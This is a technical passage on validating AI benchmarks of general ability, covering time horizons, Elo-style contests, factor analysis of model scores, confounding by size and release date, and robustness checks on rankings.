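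Measuring tasks by how long they take people is easier to understand than an abstract index, but it is less certain how well this measure works. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

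The human times are also uncertain. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so METR's data are stronger evidence about the pace of progress than about whether a model matches a person on a 20-hour task. The pace could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. The comparison with people weakens as tasks get longer, because fewer people finish and METR more often has to estimate the time.

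### Contests between systems

In a contest, the systems themselves provide the difficulty. Chess ratings work this way. In the Elo system, a player with rating $R_A$ has an expected score against a player with rating $R_B$ of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

which is the curve from item response theory with an opponent in place of an item. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. The scale has no ceiling as long as the opponents keep improving.

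To extend this beyond games, systems can set questions for one another and earn points when their opponents fail them. The rules have to stop systems from exploiting private knowledge. For example, a system could multiply two very large prime numbers and ask for the factors, which it knows but its opponent can't practically find. The answer is easy to check, but setting the question doesn't show that the system is more intelligent than its opponent.

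One design needs no judge. A system writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer, and the other systems estimate the probability of "yes". They lose more points the further their estimates are from the committed answer, and the question-setter gains points when the estimates differ widely. Asking whether a secret number is even gains no points, because sensible opponents all answer 50%. But a system can commit to a false answer to an easy question and gain points if some opponents expect the trick and others don't. The contest then partly measures skill at guessing what other systems will do.

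Contest ratings are relative to the pool of players, so they have no fixed human level. People can join the pool, as they do in chess, but their ratings are informative only while they sometimes win. A person 800 points below the leading system would have an expected score of about 1%, so the estimated gap would depend on about one win in every hundred rounds.

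## Checking that the benchmark measures general ability

A benchmark can rank systems precisely and still measure something other than general ability. If every domain uses multiple-choice questions, for example, a model that is unusually good at multiple choice may lead in all of them. A benchmark has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability its designers set out to measure. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care about a mathematics score only as evidence of whether a system can do mathematics.

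Many designers offer no such evidence. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, of which only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

### Whether scores rise and fall together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single general factor, *g*, that contributes to performance on all of them. If a benchmark's total score reflects a general ability, AI systems that do well on one of its tasks should also tend to do well on the others.

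In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found the pattern in 591 models. The table shows the correlations between four of their 12 tests. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| | Everyday scenes | US history | Arithmetic problems | Mathematical knowledge |
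|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 1 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| US history | 0.82 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.58 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Mathematical knowledge | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1 |

The first two are mainly language tests. The model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene in one and answers questions about historical passages in the other.

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that could produce such a table. With a single factor, the model is

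$$z_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i$$

where $z_i$ is a system's standardised score on test $i$, $g$ is its level on the common factor, $\lambda_i$ is the test's loading (how strongly the factor affects it) and $e_i$ is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72.

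Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. If a single general factor explains all the correlations between the tests, multiplying the two within-pair correlations gives the same result for every split, because it is always the product of the four tests' loadings on that factor. Here the products are 0.45, 0.41 and 0.66. The largest comes from pairing the two language tests and the two mathematics tests, so the tests in at least one of those pairs share something beyond the general factor.

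That extra structure is fairly weak. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. For these four tests, that sum captures 78% of the variation, and a second sum, which contrasts language with mathematics, captures another 13%. If the tests were unrelated, no sum would capture more than 25%.

### How strong the general factor is

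Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between models' scores across all 12 tests, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on mental tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the models' scores, while it usually accounts for 40% to 50% in people's. Part of the difference comes from more precise measurement. Models don't get tired, so their tests can have thousands of questions, and precise scores correlate more strongly than noisy ones. Among the shorter tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The battery was also narrow, with nine of the 12 tests drawn from MMLU.

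Older studies disagreed about how many factors underlie model performance. Burnell et al. (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Ruan et al. (2024) used a few principal components as "capability" scores to predict how models would do on other tasks. More recent work includes Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

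| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of all variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance, with five factors |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% of all variance; 74.5% of shared variance, with three factors |

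Shared variance excludes whatever is specific to a single test, so a percentage of shared variance is not comparable to a percentage of total variance. A single factor always accounts for 100% of the shared variance, so the figure is informative only when the analyst extracts several factors.

The number of factors found depends partly on the analyst's rule. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it captures more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. In Zhu's data from July 2026, the second component had a size of 0.91 (an average test counts as 1), below the threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept one factor. With only 96 models, though, it could easily miss a modest second factor. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) instead fixed the number at three for 858 questions from six benchmarks and labelled the factors quantitative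 reasoning, commonsense and resistance to misconceptions.

Krakauer suggests that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. It explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. But these samples are small. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the largest component would explain at least a third of the variance even in random data. Zhu's later and larger sample shows little sign of a decline.

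Researchers also disagree about what strong correlations mean. Ilić and Gignac take them as a sign of a general capability, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* takes them as a sign that existing benchmarks keep measuring the same thing, which would make many of them redundant. The correlations alone cannot show which interpretation is right. If a designer adds ten domains and they all correlate at 0.98, the benchmark has probably not become much broader.

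### Correlation without a common ability

Suppose half the models in a study are old and average 40% on each of two tests, while the other half are new and average 80% on both. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two tests are uncorrelated. Across the whole sample, the tests still correlate at 0.8, because the new models do better on both.

Krakauer gives several reasons to expect this in real data. Each new model is a product built to improve on the last, and models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Developers also know the benchmarks and work to raise their scores. The models in a large study may also be closely related. Kearns's data come from a leaderboard whose 4,576 entries used only 64 architectures.

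Two studies have tried to measure how much model size contributes to the correlation between tasks. Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu used release dates instead because he lacked the sizes of most commercial models. The largest factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall, so the true effect could be zero.

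Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. When he included size in the analysis and put the scores on a logistic scale, which stretches differences near chance and near 100%, two factors with 41% and 36% of the shared variance replaced the single factor with 72%. The logistic scale alone produced almost the same split, so the change seems to come mostly from the scale. A similar rescaling of Zhu's data had the opposite effect, raising the largest factor's share to 91.8%. Designers should check that their conclusions hold on more than one scale.

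Defenders of a general factor can reasonably reply that the correlations remaining after Kearns's correction are about as strong as those between people's test scores. Size and date may also be causes of real ability. In a group of children aged 6 to 16, age would make all test scores rise together, but the older children would still really be more able. Correcting for age instead measures how able each child is for their age. The corrected figure is the relevant one for a buyer choosing between models released in the same month.

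Ilić and Gignac answer the objection about near-duplicate models less convincingly. They cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 and got similar results from larger samples. But they removed duplicates by comparing scores, names and sizes, which can't show whether two differently named models share a base model.

### Whether the factor is the human one

A general factor in models, even if real, may not match the human *g*. Ilić and Gignac first tried a structure from human psychology, with reasoning, mathematics, specialist knowledge and reading as separate abilities under a general one. Two of the four abilities came out with negative variances, which are impossible. By exploring the same data, they then arrived at a general factor plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading. They leave open whether the general factor is intelligence or only achievement (learned expertise).

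Factor analysis also misses any ability that every system in a study lacks, such as long-term memory storage, which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 lacked. If all the models score zero on a task, its scores can't correlate with scores on other tasks, and the general factor among the remaining tasks could still look very strong.

To compare the two factors, a designer can give people and models the same tasks, run the factor analysis separately for each group and compare the loadings. Suppose mental arithmetic has a high loading among people but almost none among models, because nearly all the models get it right. Mental arithmetic would then affect how people rank on the total score but barely affect how models rank, so the designer could not call the total a common scale of general ability.

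### Predicting results on tasks left out

A total score is more useful if it predicts performance on tasks that the benchmark does not contain. The designer can test this with one domain at a time:

1. Set aside one domain and calculate each system's total from the others.
2. Use some of the systems to estimate how scores in the missing domain depend on the total.
3. Predict the missing scores of the remaining systems and record the errors.
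4. Make the same predictions from release date and model size alone.
5. Repeat for every domain and report the errors separately.

The comparison in step 4 matters because newer models do better at nearly everything. If the total score predicts performance in a domain no better than the model's release date does, it adds nothing for that domain.

Zhu ran a version of this test on four benchmarks based on paid work, such as customer service and computer administration. The average of the other 11 benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in their scores, compared with 46% for release date and size. Replacing the average with three factors raised the figure to 81%, but this small gain reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. The test was also fairly easy, because the 11 predictors included the other three work benchmarks. Excluding all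 four from the predictors would show whether academic tests predict paid work.

Zhu's results also show that two reasonable checks can disagree. The work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule he chose in advance, which suggests that one number is enough. But several factors predicted them slightly better than one number did. He recommends that anyone proposing a new benchmark report both results.

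Kearns's prediction errors show why the designer should report each domain separately. He estimated models' abilities from 18 tasks and predicted the nineteenth, fitting the relation on the lowest 80% of scores and testing it on the highest 20%. Users need a similar kind of prediction, since the next model will probably be stronger than the current ones. On average, his method had about a third of the squared error of a prediction from model size alone. Its average error was also lower than that of Ruan and colleagues' method, though the difference was not statistically significant. But the error differed greatly between tasks. On the same scale, it was about 0.1 for logical deduction and 5.9 for a task about the order of events.

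### Predicting from the demands of each item

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales to use instead of a total score. The scales rate what an item demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of several fields and understanding of other minds. Each starts at 0, for no demand, and the highest level in use is "5 or above". GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and 15 language models then attempted them.

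A system's ability on each scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, it will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds its ability on that scale.

To predict which items each model would solve, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate small program on the ratings and that model's results. They measured accuracy as the chance that an item the model solved was given a higher predicted probability of success than one it failed, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of training and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did as well on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones.

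These results are good evidence that demands carry over from one task to another, but they support a profile of abilities more than a single total score. The 15 models came from only three families. For benchmarks left out of training, accuracy fell most for reasoning models. Since these models now dominate, the method needs retesting on current systems.

The ability estimates are also evidence against a single common cause. Larger models differed from smaller ones mainly in having more knowledge, whereas training in step-by-step reasoning mainly improved logic, mathematics and the understanding of other minds. If one ability explained all the scores, both changes should have raised the same scales.

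A designer can use the ratings before testing any system. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam described as a test of logical reasoning also made heavy demands on several other abilities. Three tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty in that skill. Most of the 20 benchmarks required no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds, so a total score across them would give almost no information about either ability.

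### The case against measuring intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that scores on intelligence tests for AI fail to predict useful performance. The paper compares two versions of ARC with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and with tests in science, text extraction and programming. Models that lead on one benchmark often do not lead on another.

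The evidence is weak because it consists of two charts covering six benchmarks, and the paper gives neither the number of models nor a correlation coefficient. ARC is also a single type of puzzle, so if it failed to predict votes on LMArena, that would not be evidence against a broad benchmark. Zhu's results from 96 configurations on 12 benchmarks are stronger evidence, and they support the opposite conclusion.

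The conceptual argument is more persuasive. Scores on different tasks can correlate because the tasks require some of the same things, as Spearman's critics argued about people, so a designer need not assume an inner property called intelligence. Dhar and colleagues would instead measure generality, defined as average performance over the whole range of tasks that matter, together with how evenly a system succeeds on the easier ones. Someone still has to decide which tasks matter, and the benchmark can include only a few of them.

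That limit has a cost that more questions cannot remove. If the designer picks domains at random from a large pool, the standard error of the average as an estimate for the whole pool is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{nm}}$$

where $n$ is the number of domains, $m$ is the number of items in each, $\sigma_d$ is the spread of the system's true scores across domains and $\sigma_q$ is the spread of results within a domain. Take 20 domains of 50 items, with spreads of 20 and 41 points. The standard error is 4.7 points. With 5,000 items per domain it is still 4.5. Dhar and colleagues' final formula omits the first term and so makes extra items look far more valuable than they are. Real designers do not pick domains at random either, so the formula gives them no protection against a biased selection.

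### Whether the ranking is robust

If the ranking reflects general ability, it should not depend on one domain, one answer format or special preparation. A designer can test for each of these dependencies on the finished benchmark.

| Change | Procedure | Result that counts against the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a domain | Recalculate the ranking without each domain in turn; resample the items to see how much the ranking moves by chance | The order of leading systems depends on a single domain |
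| Change the format | Ask the same questions with and without answer options; test people on both versions | Gaps between models vanish or reverse by more than chance and the human results can explain |
| Train for the benchmark | Train copies of an open model on practice material without any test items; compare the gain with the gain on an outside test of the same abilities | The benchmark score rises, but the outside score does not |

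One domain can easily decide which of two systems with close scores ranks higher. Suppose a system leads its rival by an average of two points over 20 domains, and by 50 points in one of them. Without that domain, it trails by about half a point on average, so the designer should report that the lead depends on that domain. Such dependence is not always a fault, since Zhang and Hardt showed that a benchmark with varied tasks cannot keep the same ranking under every set of weights. If removing domains never changes the ranking, they may be redundant.

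Overall rank correlations can hide such changes. Zhu reports that removing benchmarks with suspected contamination from a related index left the ranking of models almost intact, with a rank correlation of 0.998. However, reversing the order of the top ten in a list of 100 models would also give a correlation of 0.998. The designer should therefore check the leading systems separately, because they are the ones buyers and journalists compare.

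Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed, by changing the question format, that newer models' lead on MMLU depended on lettered options. Changing the format can also change the difficulty, so people should take both versions of the test.

The training check requires models that outsiders can train, and its result may not apply to closed models. The check also tests the assumption by Gordienko and colleagues that training on one task does not change performance on others. If training in one domain also raises scores in unrelated domains with different formats, that is better evidence of a common ability than any correlation between existing models. The gains across subjects on Reasoning Gym do not meet that standard, because all its tasks come from the same set of generators.
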